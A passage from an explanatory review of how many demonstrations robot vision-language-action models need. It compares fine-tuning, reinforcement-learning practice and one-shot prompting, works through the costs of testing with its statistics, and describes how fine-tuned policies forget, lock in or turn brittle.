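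Models given fewer demonstrations also trained for fewer steps, because Chand and Villa Floran made six to eight passes through whatever demonstrations a model had. One pass through all of LIBERO-Spatial takes roughly 1,070 steps, so seven passes through 25 demonstrations take only about 430. With the full data, π0.5 needed 200 steps to reach 70 per cent, while N1.5 needed 1,400 and N1.6 needed 2,600. N1.6's 4.5 per cent with 25 demonstrations may therefore reflect too little training as much as too little data. Chand and Villa Floran also trained the GR00T models at one-fifth of the π models' learning rate, and they call the comparison between the two families indicative only.

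All of these results come from a simulator, where the gripper never wears out.

### A real arm, a ball and a basket

On a real robot, pre-training gave a similar head start, but it may not have lasted. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) used an SO-101, a small arm whose parts cost a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to pick up a green felt ball and put it in a basket while ignoring two red balls. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations of about 17 seconds each. Cowling set 25 aside, trained four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 of the rest, and tested them on the same ten arrangements of the balls, for a total of 1,340 scored rollouts.

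Two of the policies, ACT and Diffusion Policy, had no robot pre-training. ACT is a transformer that predicts action chunks, and Diffusion Policy generates them by removing noise in steps. The other two were VLAs, π0.5 and SmolVLA. SmolVLA is a compact model that its developers pre-trained on recordings shared by a community of robot builders. In both, Cowling trained the action expert and froze the backbone. The table gives successes out of 40 rollouts for three of the four policies. Diffusion Policy had an additional problem with its recordings.

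| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 16 | 2 |
| 25 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| 50 | 18 | 27 | 21 |
| 100 | 37 | 30 | 14 |
| 200 | 35 | 29 | 15 |

In Cowling's tests, π0.5 did far better than the policies without pre-training when given 12 or 25 demonstrations. But each doubling of the data multiplied ACT's odds of success by 3.9, compared with 1.4 for π0.5. ACT led by 18 points at 100 demonstrations and 15 at 200, though with only forty rollouts per figure, gaps of less than about 25 points could be due to chance. The results therefore support a large advantage for the pre-trained model when data is scarce, but they do not establish that ACT is better when data is plentiful.

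π0.5's flat curve may have more to do with the training than with the model. Cowling gave every π0.5 run 6,000 steps regardless of how many demonstrations it had. With 12 demonstrations, the policy went through its data 31 times, but with 200 it did so only about twice. This is the reverse of the problem with the LIBERO budgets, where the smallest datasets got the shortest training. In both studies, the amount of data and the amount of training change together, so neither measures the effect of data alone.

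Another possible cause is the frozen backbone, one of three explanations Cowling lists. π0.5's success rate on the real arm levelled off at around 70 to 75 per cent, much as it did on LIBERO-Spatial when Chand and Villa Floran froze the same backbone. There, the frozen model reached 64 per cent with 100 demonstrations, less than it reached with 25 when every weight was trainable. The similar plateaus could be a coincidence, as the tasks have little in common. Still, full fine-tuning might have kept π0.5 ahead of ACT for longer.

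More demonstrations cannot make up for a poor training recipe. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA adapters on some of the action expert's attention matrices and a few small projections, which amounted to 0.07 per cent of the model's weights. This version succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts and did no better with more data. Raising the learning rate tenfold took one such model from 0 successes in 10 rollouts to 5 in 10, which suggests that it had not been learning enough from its existing demonstrations.

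Such a team could also misjudge its progress, because ten attempts are a weak test. When Cowling ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten arrangements, the two scores differed by two successes on average. Two checkpoints would have to differ by about six successes in ten to distinguish the gap from chance.

### GR00T 2

NVIDIA claims that its newest model needs far fewer demonstrations. Docca (2026) announced GR00T 2 for the company in *Practice Makes Precise* on 9 November 2026, as part of a shift towards delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Infobae reports that in the company's test on fifty tasks the model had not practised, one demonstration per task raised the average success rate from 40 to 71 per cent, and five raised it to 95 per cent. Five demonstrations amounted to less than three minutes of robot data, and fine-tuning took about half an hour on a consumer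 graphics card. The developers of π0 used at least five hours of recordings for each fine-tuned task, though the tasks were different.

The way NVIDIA chose the fifty tasks limits what these figures mean. According to a TechRepublic report relayed by Infobae, NVIDIA states in its documentation that it picked them from tasks on which the model had already passed 80 per cent after five demonstrations. The average over such tasks will therefore be above 80 per cent, apart from chance variation if NVIDIA tested them again. If engineers tried a hundred new tasks with five demonstrations each, and the model averaged 95 per cent on half of them and 40 per cent on the other half, the overall average would be 67.5 per cent. If they reported only the better half, it would be 95 per cent.

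Chance can inflate the result further. If each task gets ten attempts, a policy with a true success rate of 70 per cent will pass the threshold about 15 per cent of the time by succeeding on nine or ten. The 40 and 71 per cent figures are probably too high as well, because the tasks a model learns quickly tend to be ones it can already partly do. Even so, the test shows that GR00T 2 can learn dozens of tasks from a few minutes of data each. It does not show how likely a buyer's own task is to be one of them, which would require knowing how many tasks fell short of 80 per cent.

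The reduction in demonstrations also depends on how much data NVIDIA used for pre-training. GR00T 2's pre-training data totals about 436,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 200 years to record the video from head-worn cameras and nearly 12 more to record the teleoperated robot data. According to NVIDIA, GR00T N1.7 had about 32,000 hours of robot and human recordings and 8,000 hours of simulated data, less than a tenth of GR00T 2's total.

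A controlled test suggests that the human video helped. *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* reports that NVIDIA pre-trained with increasing shares of this video, from none to all of it, and compared the results on 72 tasks for Dexter, a robot with two mechanical hands. On the real robot, the score rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The Russian report calls these figures success rates, while 易 (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes them as task progress.

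Whether NVIDIA's teleoperated data saves more time than it took to collect depends on how many people use the model. In the assembly study with the UR5e arm, operators recorded 200 demonstrations per task at about 25 seconds each. If five had been enough, they would have saved about 80 minutes per task. At that rate, users would have to adapt the model to some 17,000 tasks to save as many hours as NVIDIA spent. No single factory has that many tasks, but the users of a freely available model might between them. It is also far from certain that five demonstrations would be enough for a robot to learn to seat a bolt or a bearing.

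### Bad recordings

Demonstrations can differ greatly in usefulness, so a count alone can mislead, as Diffusion Policy's results on the ball task show. The operator usually paused before moving the arm, so the demonstrations began with a median of 2.8 seconds of idle time. When Cowling trained Diffusion Policy on the original recordings, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the idle openings and trained the same recipe again, the arm failed to start in only 15 of 150. Successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150.

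Trimming the demonstrations improved the policy more than adding any number of them within the tested range. The policy succeeded in 25 of 50 rollouts when trained on 50 trimmed demonstrations, but in only 2 of 20 when trained on 200 untrimmed ones. Trimming removed 17 per cent of the recorded images.

The length of an action chunk may partly explain why some policies froze. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 actions at 30 per second, which covers 1.6 seconds. In a typical recording, the arm stays still for at least that long before moving, so the policy learns to stay still whenever the arm is in its starting position. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, so most of its chunks from that position include the first movement, and it never froze. SmolVLA's chunks are about as short as Diffusion Policy's, and its arm failed to start in 94 of 200 rollouts. When the arm did start, success rose from 11 per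 cent with 12 demonstrations to 71 per cent with 200. But π0.5 started every time, although it also has short chunks and learned from the same untrimmed recordings, and Cowling has no explanation for this.

The result is unusually clear for work on real robots, though not perfect. Cowling tested the trimmed and untrimmed models on different days, but a control model trained on the original recordings still froze in nine of ten rollouts when tested alongside the trimmed ones. Two other untrimmed models, retrained with a running average of the weights, started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, so idle frames do not always cause the failure.

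### Variety, length and precision

Even with clean recordings, the number of demonstrations a team needs depends on how much the robot's surroundings will vary. A hundred were enough for ACT in Cowling's tests, where the table and cameras stayed the same and the balls always lay within the area the demonstrations had covered. The experiment did not test ACT on another table or with a different ball.

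Cowling summarises a study by Lin and colleagues (2025), which found that the variety of environments and objects in a policy's training data mattered more for its performance in new settings than the number of demonstrations in each. Performance followed an approximate power law in the number of environments and objects, meaning that each doubling of the number changed the result by roughly the same factor. A team that can record 200 demonstrations and wants a robot for many kitchens would therefore probably do better to spread them over twenty kitchens than to record them all in one.

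Longer tasks raise the requirement because every step is another chance to fail. If a policy completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes a task of k steps with probability

p^k

A policy that succeeds at each step 95 per cent of the time completes a ten-step task about 60 per cent of the time. With 50 demonstrations, π0 succeeded 43 to 63 per cent of the time on LIBERO's three suites of short tasks but 14.5 per cent of the time on LIBERO-Long. The training steps that Chand and Villa Floran report imply that one LIBERO-Long demonstration contains roughly twice as many recorded moments as one from LIBERO-Spatial, so π0 did worse on long tasks even though the same number of demonstrations gave it more data.

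Developers can also reduce the effect of task length without recording more demonstrations. In NVIDIA's tests, GR00T 2 alone assembled three kinds of toy in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts. Adding a separate reasoning model, which split the job into stages and checked progress on each, raised this to 97 or 98, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей*. However, this arrangement can be slow. Infobae reports that in a waste-sorting task, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions.

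Precision is harder to isolate, but the recordings from the ball task show that a policy needs more demonstrations to learn to grasp than to reach. With 12 demonstrations, ACT closed its gripper beside the ball in 47 of 60 rollouts. With 25 or 50, it usually got the ball between its jaws but then lost its grip in about a quarter of rollouts. It needed 100 to both reach and hold the ball almost every time. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the ball in at least 37 of 40 rollouts. Its precision over the last few millimetres hardly improved after that, and it carried the ball in only 28 to 31 rollouts however many demonstrations it was trained on.

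Tighter tolerances should make this worse. In the assembly study, full fine-tuning used twice as many demonstrations per task as ACT needed for a soft ball, but π0's average task progress on bolts and bearings was only 0.76. The two experiments used different arms, models and scoring, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the tighter tolerances.

### Laboratory work and surgery

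In specialised work, the people who know the task often do not know how to steer a robot. GR00T 2 may offer a way around this. 易 describes a chemistry task in which the robot had to line a funnel with filter paper and wet it. The robot learned the task only from recordings of people, with no teleoperated demonstrations, and succeeded in 65 per cent of attempts. Although it needed no robot demonstrations of the task, it did need the human recordings, and the model still needs general movement data from the robot itself. A failure rate of about one in three would also be too high for most laboratories.

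Wang and colleagues (2026) used 160 demonstrations to train ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0 on a surgical task, following a suture with an open-source arm. According to Cowling's summary of their results, π0 performed best and was the most data-efficient. On the ball task, however, ACT had caught up with the newer π0.5 by 100 demonstrations. Suture following may benefit more from pre-training, or the results may differ because Cowling trained π0.5 with a frozen backbone and on a short schedule.

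A ranking on one isolated skill does not show that 160 demonstrations are enough for use on patients. Testing may take more attempts than training. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than once in a hundred attempts, a team needs about 300 attempts in a row without a failure. That is nearly twice the number of demonstrations used to train the arm to follow the suture.

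## What adaptation costs, and whether retraining can be avoided

Besides demonstrations, a team adapting a policy pays for robot time, computing and testing, and it pays for most of these again whenever the parts or the workplace layout change. Several developers now offer models that learn a task from a single example without any change to their weights. This would remove only some of the costs.

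### A worked example

Teleoperation occupies a robot and a person at the same time. Potter (2026) adds in *How to Train Your Robot* that operators often can't feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work hard to record well. As he understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. Sorting good recordings from bad ones also costs money. According to Skild AI's *Introducing S1*, a company post from August 2026, the firm spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar spent collecting data.

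Suppose a small manufacturer wants one arm to press a bearing into a housing and needs 200 good demonstrations, as many as each task had in the UR5e assembly study. The prices are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic: $40 an hour for the operator, $20 an hour for the robot and its work cell, and $3 an hour for a rented data-centre graphics card. Each recording or test attempt takes two minutes, including resetting the parts, so it costs $2 in operator and robot time. The operator discards one recording in three.

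| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recording demonstrations | 300 recordings, 200 of them usable | $600 |
| Training | 24 hours on one card | $72 |
| Comparing three checkpoints | 40 attempts each | $240 |
| Final test | 299 attempts | $598 |
| Total | | $1,510 |

Testing costs $838, more than the $672 for recording and training together. Computing would still be a small part of the total at three times the price. The table excludes the cost of the engineer who mounts the cameras, connects the arm to the training software and sets its safety limits. Two days of that work at $100 an hour would cost more than everything in the table.

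The costs also recur. If a supplier changes the shape of the housing, 50 new demonstrations might be enough to update the policy. Recording them costs $150 at the same discard rate, and another training run costs $72. The manufacturer also has to spend another $598 to repeat the final test, because the earlier one covered the old weights and housing. With five such changes a year, it would spend $1,110 on recording and training and $2,990 on testing.

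### Why a test takes so many attempts

On the low-cost arm from the ball task, the best policy succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts, or 92.5 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard way to find which true success rates are compatible with such a result, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.925 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 80 to 97 per cent. The policy might therefore fail once in 33 attempts or once in five, and a production manager would plan very differently for the two.

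Showing that failures are rare takes many more attempts. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy fails less than 1 per cent of the time, it must succeed about 300 times in a row. A policy that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of succeeding n times in a row, which first drops below 5 per cent at n = 299. A test that allows one failure needs 473 attempts.

Even a policy that meets the standard will often fail this test. One that fails once in 200 attempts fails half as often as the standard allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 attempts without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, a policy would have to fail only about once in 2,800 attempts. The team can't restart the count after each failure, because almost any working policy will eventually produce 299 successes in a row. The result also holds only for the conditions of the test, and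 a new batch of bearings or a change in the lighting may fall outside them.

### Why imitation falls short

With behaviour cloning, it is fairly easy to get a robot to succeed some of the time but hard to get it to succeed nearly every time. In its explanation of *π∗0.6*, Physical Intelligence attributes this to compounding errors. If the gripper is slightly out of place, the next camera images differ from those in the demonstrations. The policy is less reliable on unfamiliar images, so its next error tends to be larger.

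The ability to recover from slips therefore greatly affects how often a policy succeeds. Suppose a task takes 100 action chunks and the policy has a 1 per cent chance of slipping in each. If every slip ends the attempt, the policy completes the task 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it slips just as often but recovers from nine slips in ten, it completes the task 90 per cent of the time.

A stronger pre-trained model does not solve the problem by itself. When Physical Intelligence fine-tuned π0.6 on a set of difficult tasks without reinforcement learning, the policies succeeded 52 per cent of the time on average, and the company describes them as often inconsistent. An ordinary vision-language model fine-tuned for comparison completed none of the tasks, so pre-training on robot data made a large difference, but not enough for a production line. Imitation also tends to limit a robot to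 the speed of its operator, who may be slow because the controls are awkward.

### Practice with corrections and rewards

The method in *π∗0.6*, called RECAP, adds practice on the robot. The developers first fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task, then let it run. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator takes over when the robot makes a mistake. These corrections are useful because they start from situations the model itself got into, which ordinary demonstrations may never contain.

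Most of the new recordings show the policy's own behaviour, good and bad, and a policy trained simply to copy them would learn to repeat its mistakes. The developers therefore train a second network, a value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. It assigns a large penalty to situations that lead to failure. They then score each stretch of movement by its advantage, meaning how much better or worse it went than the value function predicted:

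A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Here N is the number of steps taken and V is minus the predicted number of steps remaining. If the prediction falls from 100 steps to 40 while the robot takes 50, the advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot drops a shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −50 − 120 + 100 = −70.

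A value function can help trace a failure to the movement that caused it. A robot making espresso may pick up the portafilter, the handled filter basket, at a bad angle but have difficulty only when locking it into the machine. After the bad grasp, a good value function already predicts that the attempt will take longer or fail, so the grasp gets the low score.

The developers then retrain the policy on all the recordings. With each stretch of movement, the model receives a text label that marks the advantage as positive if it exceeds a threshold for the task, and negative otherwise. Operators' corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot works, the program always supplies the positive label to prompt the better kind of movement. The developers can repeat the whole cycle, starting each round of training from the original pre-trained weights to keep errors from building up.

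Training to fold T-shirts and shorts used 300 attempts on four robots in each of two rounds, without corrections. Success passed 90 per cent after the first round, and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, rose by half over the two rounds. For assembling cardboard boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an operator ready to intervene. Throughput fell after the first round and reached twice its original level after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes correctly within the ten-minute limit about 90 per cent of the time. On making espresso and on a harder laundry task, practice more than doubled throughput and cut failures by about half.

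The two rounds of box assembly add up to 1,920 attempts. If each had taken the full ten minutes, they would have occupied the robots for 320 hours. At the earlier example's rate of $20 an hour, that would cost $6,400, excluding the labour of labelling results, stepping in to correct mistakes and resetting the scene between attempts. With a success rate of 90 per cent, somebody also has to deal with one box in ten, although most of the failures came from running out of time, which usually does less harm than crushing a box.

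Practice works better when the goal is narrow. The developers ran two rounds of 600 attempts on a single orange T-shirt, which always started flat in a position the earlier policy often handled badly. The new policy folded it with the collar up 97 per cent of the time, with no corrections. Its 3 per cent failure rate is still three times the rate that the 299-attempt test is designed to rule out.

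These are the developer's own results. Amin (2026) later presented the method at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, but reviewers do not repeat robot trials. The demonstrations outside the laboratory are still impressive. They include 13 hours of continuous espresso making and the assembly of boxes that a factory used for packaging. A customer that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models reports, on a page the company published, that π0.6 improved its success rates and cycle times. The customer still employs a remote team to intervene when robots get stuck.

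### One video or a few seconds of movement

Fine-tuning and practice both change the weights. The alternative is to keep the weights fixed and change the context, which is everything the network receives as input when it runs. In the notation of Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Physical Experience*, the policy draws its next action from

a ~ π_θ( · | c)

where θ stands for the weights and c for the context. Fine-tuning changes θ. A prompt, such as a video of the task, changes c. The approach is familiar from chatbots, which can follow a pattern after one or two examples in the conversation. It has a limit, which the review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) notes: the context can hold only so much, and the model loses whatever no longer fits.

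Skild AI's S1 takes its instructions from a video of a person doing the task. In pre-training, demonstrations replaced written instructions. A demonstration could come from a different scene, camera angle or body, so the network had to learn to translate the demonstrator's actions into movements for its own robot. The company shows S1 potting a plant, cooking a pancake, making coffee and assembling a kit, in runs of up to ten minutes, and states that none of these tasks was in the training data. For the plant, the robot started moving 11 minutes after recording began.

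To measure the benefit of video prompts, Skild AI trained two versions of the model on the same data, one that takes videos and one that takes written instructions. With 100,000 hours of data, the video version completed 66 per cent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks and the language version 9 per cent. With 1,000 hours, on familiar tasks, the language version did better, scoring 53 per cent to the video version's 43. Video prompts therefore seem to need a very large amount of pre-training before they work better than written instructions.

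The 66 per cent is a success rate per step, and a person intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the figure therefore doesn't show how often S1 finishes a whole job unaided. By the formula for long tasks, pᵏ, S1 would complete a ten-step task 1.6 per cent of the time (0.66¹⁰). That estimate is probably too low, because S1 often tries again after a mistake. Even at the 86 per cent that the language version reached after fine-tuning on 2,000 demonstrations, the same formula gives only 22 per cent.

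Skild AI estimates that one video is as useful as about 380 demonstrations, the number its language version needed to reach 66 per cent. This figure depends heavily on the comparison model. NVIDIA reports large gains for GR00T 2 from five demonstrations, so another model might need far fewer than 380, although the tasks were different. DataNorth's *Skild AI launches S1* notes that Skild has released no paper and that outsiders can't test its model.

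GEN-1.5, a model from the company Generalist, takes a recording of 3 to 12 seconds as its example. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* calls these recordings "physical prompts". They combine camera images with the movements made by a person using hand-held grippers or by the robot itself. On ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, the model succeeded 59 per cent of the time on average after a single example. Its 30-second memory has to hold both the example and the current camera images, so a ten-minute demonstration like those for S1 would not fit.

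The company also reports 83 per cent after ten gradient steps (ten updates of the weights) on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. This is a very light form of fine-tuning; the assembly study with π0 used 60,000 steps. The ten steps changed GEN-1.5's weights by less than 0.15 per cent, and Generalist suggests that such a small change mostly rearranges what the model has already learned. It also concedes that skills from a prompt are more brittle than those from fine-tuning. Humanoid Guide's *Generalist unveils GEN-1.5 for one shot physical learning* notes that the company's announcement includes no independent validation.

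*Robots Acquire Manipulation Skills in Seconds from a Single Human Video* presents HOST, a research method that predicts how the scene should develop and aligns this prediction with the progress of the video. HOST averaged 62 per cent success and took 29 seconds to acquire a skill, which the paper puts at 507 times faster than fine-tuning on 50 robot demonstrations. This implies that fine-tuning took about four hours, and the fine-tuned model still had a lower success rate than HOST. The result makes the companies' claims for S1 and GEN-1.5 more plausible, although neither model was tested. HOST's success rate is also in the same range as theirs, about 60 per cent, which is useful for a first attempt but far below what a factory needs.

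### Coaching and a record of past attempts

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, April 2026) describes a Physical Intelligence model that lets a person talk a robot through a new task. The developers trained the model to follow short instructions for each step, such as "open the fridge door", so a coach can break an unfamiliar task into steps the model can already follow. Coaching doesn't change the model's weights, but the coach has to be there every time. The developers then fine-tune a second copy of the model on the coaching sessions to produce the next instruction, so the robot can work without a coach. This method replaces teleoperated demonstrations with spoken ones, but it still involves retraining.

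The main example is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, which π0.7 fails to do alone but manages with coaching. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* questions how new the task was. The developers found two episodes of a robot closing an air fryer in their data, along with some air fryer episodes from an open dataset. In a video from that dataset, a Franka arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside, which is very close to the test. The developers consider these episodes quite different from the test but admit that, with so much data, they can hardly be certain which tasks are new.

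π0.7 also matches the specialised π∗0.6 policies at laundry, espresso and boxes without further training for each task, according to the company. Its training data, however, included recordings of policies that had already improved through reinforcement learning. Some of the practice that the specialists needed may therefore have reached π0.7 through these recordings, and a task that no specialist has practised might not go as well.

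Zeng and colleagues did without a robot model altogether. They connected GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general reasoning model, to a pair of arms with grippers and three cameras. The model looks at the images and issues one command at a time, such as a new position for one hand. Conventional software checks the command against the robot's limits and carries it out. The team tried 12 tasks, three times each, under three conditions:

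| Condition | Successes in 36 attempts |
|---|---|
| No memory of earlier commands | 2 |
| Memory of earlier images, commands and results | 19 |
| LEXP: memory, a planner and a record of lessons | 23 |

LEXP is the team's own addition. After each command, a separate module compares what the robot was supposed to do with what the cameras recorded. It records lessons and when they apply, then selects relevant ones as advice for the next command. In one task, the robot had to move bread with tongs whose tips the cameras could barely see. On the first attempt, the model took 333 seconds to find a way to get a better view. On the next two, with the lesson recorded, it started moving a free arm's camera into position after 88 and 83 seconds.

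Most of the improvement came from ordinary memory. Without it, the model could not use the result of its last command, so the jump from 2 to 19 successes mainly reflects being able to correct a movement within an attempt. The further rise to 23 is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. When the team removed the stored lessons but kept the planner on three tasks, successes fell from seven in nine attempts to three in nine. This suggests the lessons help, but nine attempts are too few to be sure.

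Zeng and colleagues work at universities and a robotics company, not at OpenAI, so their study is an outside test of GPT-6 Astra on a robot. The benefit depends on the model. With the same memory, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 succeeded in 11 of 36 attempts, while OpenAI's Sol 5.6 never succeeded. All attempts to fold a towel or sweep up debris failed in every condition. Both tasks need two arms to work together. The approach avoids the cost of training but adds a running cost, because each attempt can take up to 100 calls to a large model. *RoboDoctor* (2026), which also uses a record of experience with fixed weights, offers no guarantee that each revision improves performance.

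### Is adaptation now cheap?

Generalist argues that once a model has had enough pre-training, "the cost of adaptation becomes negligible". The argument works only if a new task takes just a few examples, the robot then performs well enough to use, collecting examples was the main expense, and more scale will remove the remaining failures.

There is good evidence that adapting a model now takes fewer examples. S1, GEN-1.5, HOST and GR00T 2 all learn at least some tasks from one to five examples, and it is unlikely that all four results are artefacts. But the companies chose their own tasks, so the caution about NVIDIA's choice of tasks also applies to Skild AI and Generalist.

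Performance results suggest that high success rates still require further training. One example gives success rates of about 60 per cent. GEN-1.5 needed about 50 demonstrations per task to reach 83 per cent, and π∗0.6 needed hundreds or thousands of attempts to pass 90. Generalist presents results for its previous model, GEN-1, that each still required recording about an hour of robot data, far less than the tens or hundreds of hours that Skild AI considers normal for moderately complex tasks.

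Demonstrations were not the main expense in the bearing example either. If five had been enough, recording them would have cost about $15 instead of $600, and the total would have fallen from $1,510 to about $925, nine-tenths of it for testing. Cheaper demonstrations also don't reduce the work that *Neuro Inspired Robotics* finds people still have to do: choosing what a robot should attempt next, deciding when its weights need an update and verifying that the update was an improvement.

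The main dispute is whether scale will remove the remaining failures. Those who expect it to can point to Skild AI's curves, which were still rising at 100,000 hours, and to GEN-1.5, whose predictions kept improving through more than eight months of pre-training. The order-packing customer likewise says that VLAs improve with "data scale rather than engineering hours". If this continues, a manufacturer could wait for a better model instead of perfecting its own. But the curves measure average success and prediction error, so they are little guide to the last few per cent of failures, which may come from unusual situations that additional data rarely contains.

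Sceptics doubt that data alone will be enough. Brad Porter, a robotics executive, has warned that amassing data without a mature architecture can be expensive and ineffective, according to a second-hand account in BestHub's *Generalist’s GEN-1 Robot Model Achieves 99% Task Success and Emergent Physical Reasoning*. Conventional engineering can instead reduce how much the policy has to learn. A fixture can hold every housing in the same position, and a planner can bring the arm close to the housing along a path an engineer can check. The LEXP experiments already divide the work this way, with a general model choosing positions and ordinary control software moving the arm.

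How much this saves depends on where the policy fails. In the ball task, π0.5 mostly failed in the last few millimetres, so a planner would have helped little, but a gripper shaped to hold the ball might have helped a lot. Fixtures and special grippers also take engineering hours and may have to change with the part, so they make most sense for a product that stays the same for years. A workshop that handles a new part every week would gain more from a model that learns from a video, if the workshop can tolerate the model's failures.

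Both approaches need the 299 test attempts for each task that has to be reliable, but prompting can require less retesting than fine-tuning. A new video for one task doesn't change the weights, so earlier tests of the robot's other tasks remain valid, unless the tasks share a record of lessons, as they can in LEXP. Fine-tuning a shared policy may change how it performs its other tasks. If the manufacturer's arm did ten tasks, retesting them all would cost $5,980, about four times as much as the original adaptation.

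## What a model can lose when it is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning a shared policy can damage its earlier abilities in several ways. The policy can forget skills or knowledge from earlier training. It can also develop lock-in, where it keeps doing the task it was fine-tuned on when told to do another. Or it can become brittle and fail at the fine-tuned task after a small change of scene. A policy can have one of these faults without the others, so a team needs a separate test for each.

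Suppose a team fine-tunes a general policy on 80 recordings of an arm putting the right-hand of two cups into a box. To check for forgetting, the team can have the arm fold a shirt before and after fine-tuning. A policy that folds as well as before may still take the right-hand cup when told to take the left. To check for lock-in, the team leaves the cups where they are and changes "right" to "left" in the instruction. This test can't reveal brittleness, because the scene is the same as in training. To check for brittleness, the team moves the camera a few centimetres and repeats the trained instruction. A policy that ignores its instructions could pass this test, because the right-hand cup is still the correct one.

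Forgetting is easy to misdiagnose. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a fine-tuned model produces gibberish when asked about a picture, it may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped writing answers in the expected form. Direct evidence on forgetting is also scarcer than on the other two losses, because the experiments below test fine-tuned policies on variations of the new task and not on the old tasks.

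### Why ignoring the instruction costs nothing

A dataset might contain two tasks. In scene A, a tin of soup stands on the left and a carton of milk on the right. The instruction is always "put the soup in the basket", and the arm reaches left, which we can write as −1. In scene B, the instruction is always "put the bowl on the plate", and the arm reaches right (+1).

A policy that finds the named object predicts every recorded action correctly, so its loss is zero. A second policy that ignores the words also has zero loss, because the recorded action is always −1 in scene A and +1 in scene B. A third policy that ignores where objects are, and has learned only that "soup" means left and "bowl" means right, has zero loss too. Training only lowers the loss, so nothing in the data favours the first policy over the other two. But the other two can fail when the instruction or the layout changes.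 If the second policy is told to fetch the milk in scene A, it takes the soup. If the soup and the milk are swapped and the third policy is told to fetch the soup, it reaches left and takes the milk.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, write this condition as

H(task | scene) ≈ 0 and H(task | instruction) ≈ 0

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the task once one of the two is known. Both hold in three of the four LIBERO suites. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the second does.

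More recordings of the same kind would not help. Suppose instead that half the recordings in scene A ask for the milk and show the arm reaching right. The scene now leaves one bit of uncertainty about which way to reach. A policy that ignores the words and predicts a single value has an average squared error of at least 1 in that scene, so using the instruction now lowers the loss. However, a policy that replays a fixed path for each instruction still fits the recordings until some of them show the soup on the right.

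### Moved cameras and displaced objects

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the brittleness of ten fine-tuned models by changing LIBERO's scenes in seven ways, one at a time. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions and also uses a wrist camera.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
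|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

The wrist camera seems to account for much of OpenVLA-OFT's robustness. A version without it fell to 16.8 per cent when the external camera moved. The layout figures combine two kinds of change. Adding distracting objects barely lowered the scores of π0 and several other models, but moving the target object lowered them sharply.

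Newer models are more robust. The complete benchmark has 10,030 variants, each run once, according to *DIVA* (2026). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model with no extra training scores 80 per cent across all of them, compared with 97 per cent on ordinary LIBERO. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6 per cent for π0.5. The world-action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2 per cent when the arm starts in a different pose, but only 60.9 per cent when the camera moves. Such totals are not always comparable, because some developers also train on a varied dataset that comes with the benchmark, an option that *Libra-VLA* (2026) describes.

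Some of this brittleness comes from how a policy expresses its actions. If it outputs movements in coordinates fixed to the room, the same grasp needs different numbers whenever the arm starts somewhere else. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) instead uses coordinates that depend on the current observation, and reports its largest gains when the camera or starting pose changes. Its model still reached only 70 per cent on camera changes and 66 per cent on starting-pose changes.

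In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved the objects. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero, while π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts on LIBERO-Goal. When the researchers increased the displacement gradually, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 simulator units, and π0.5 beyond about 0.4. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from one scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

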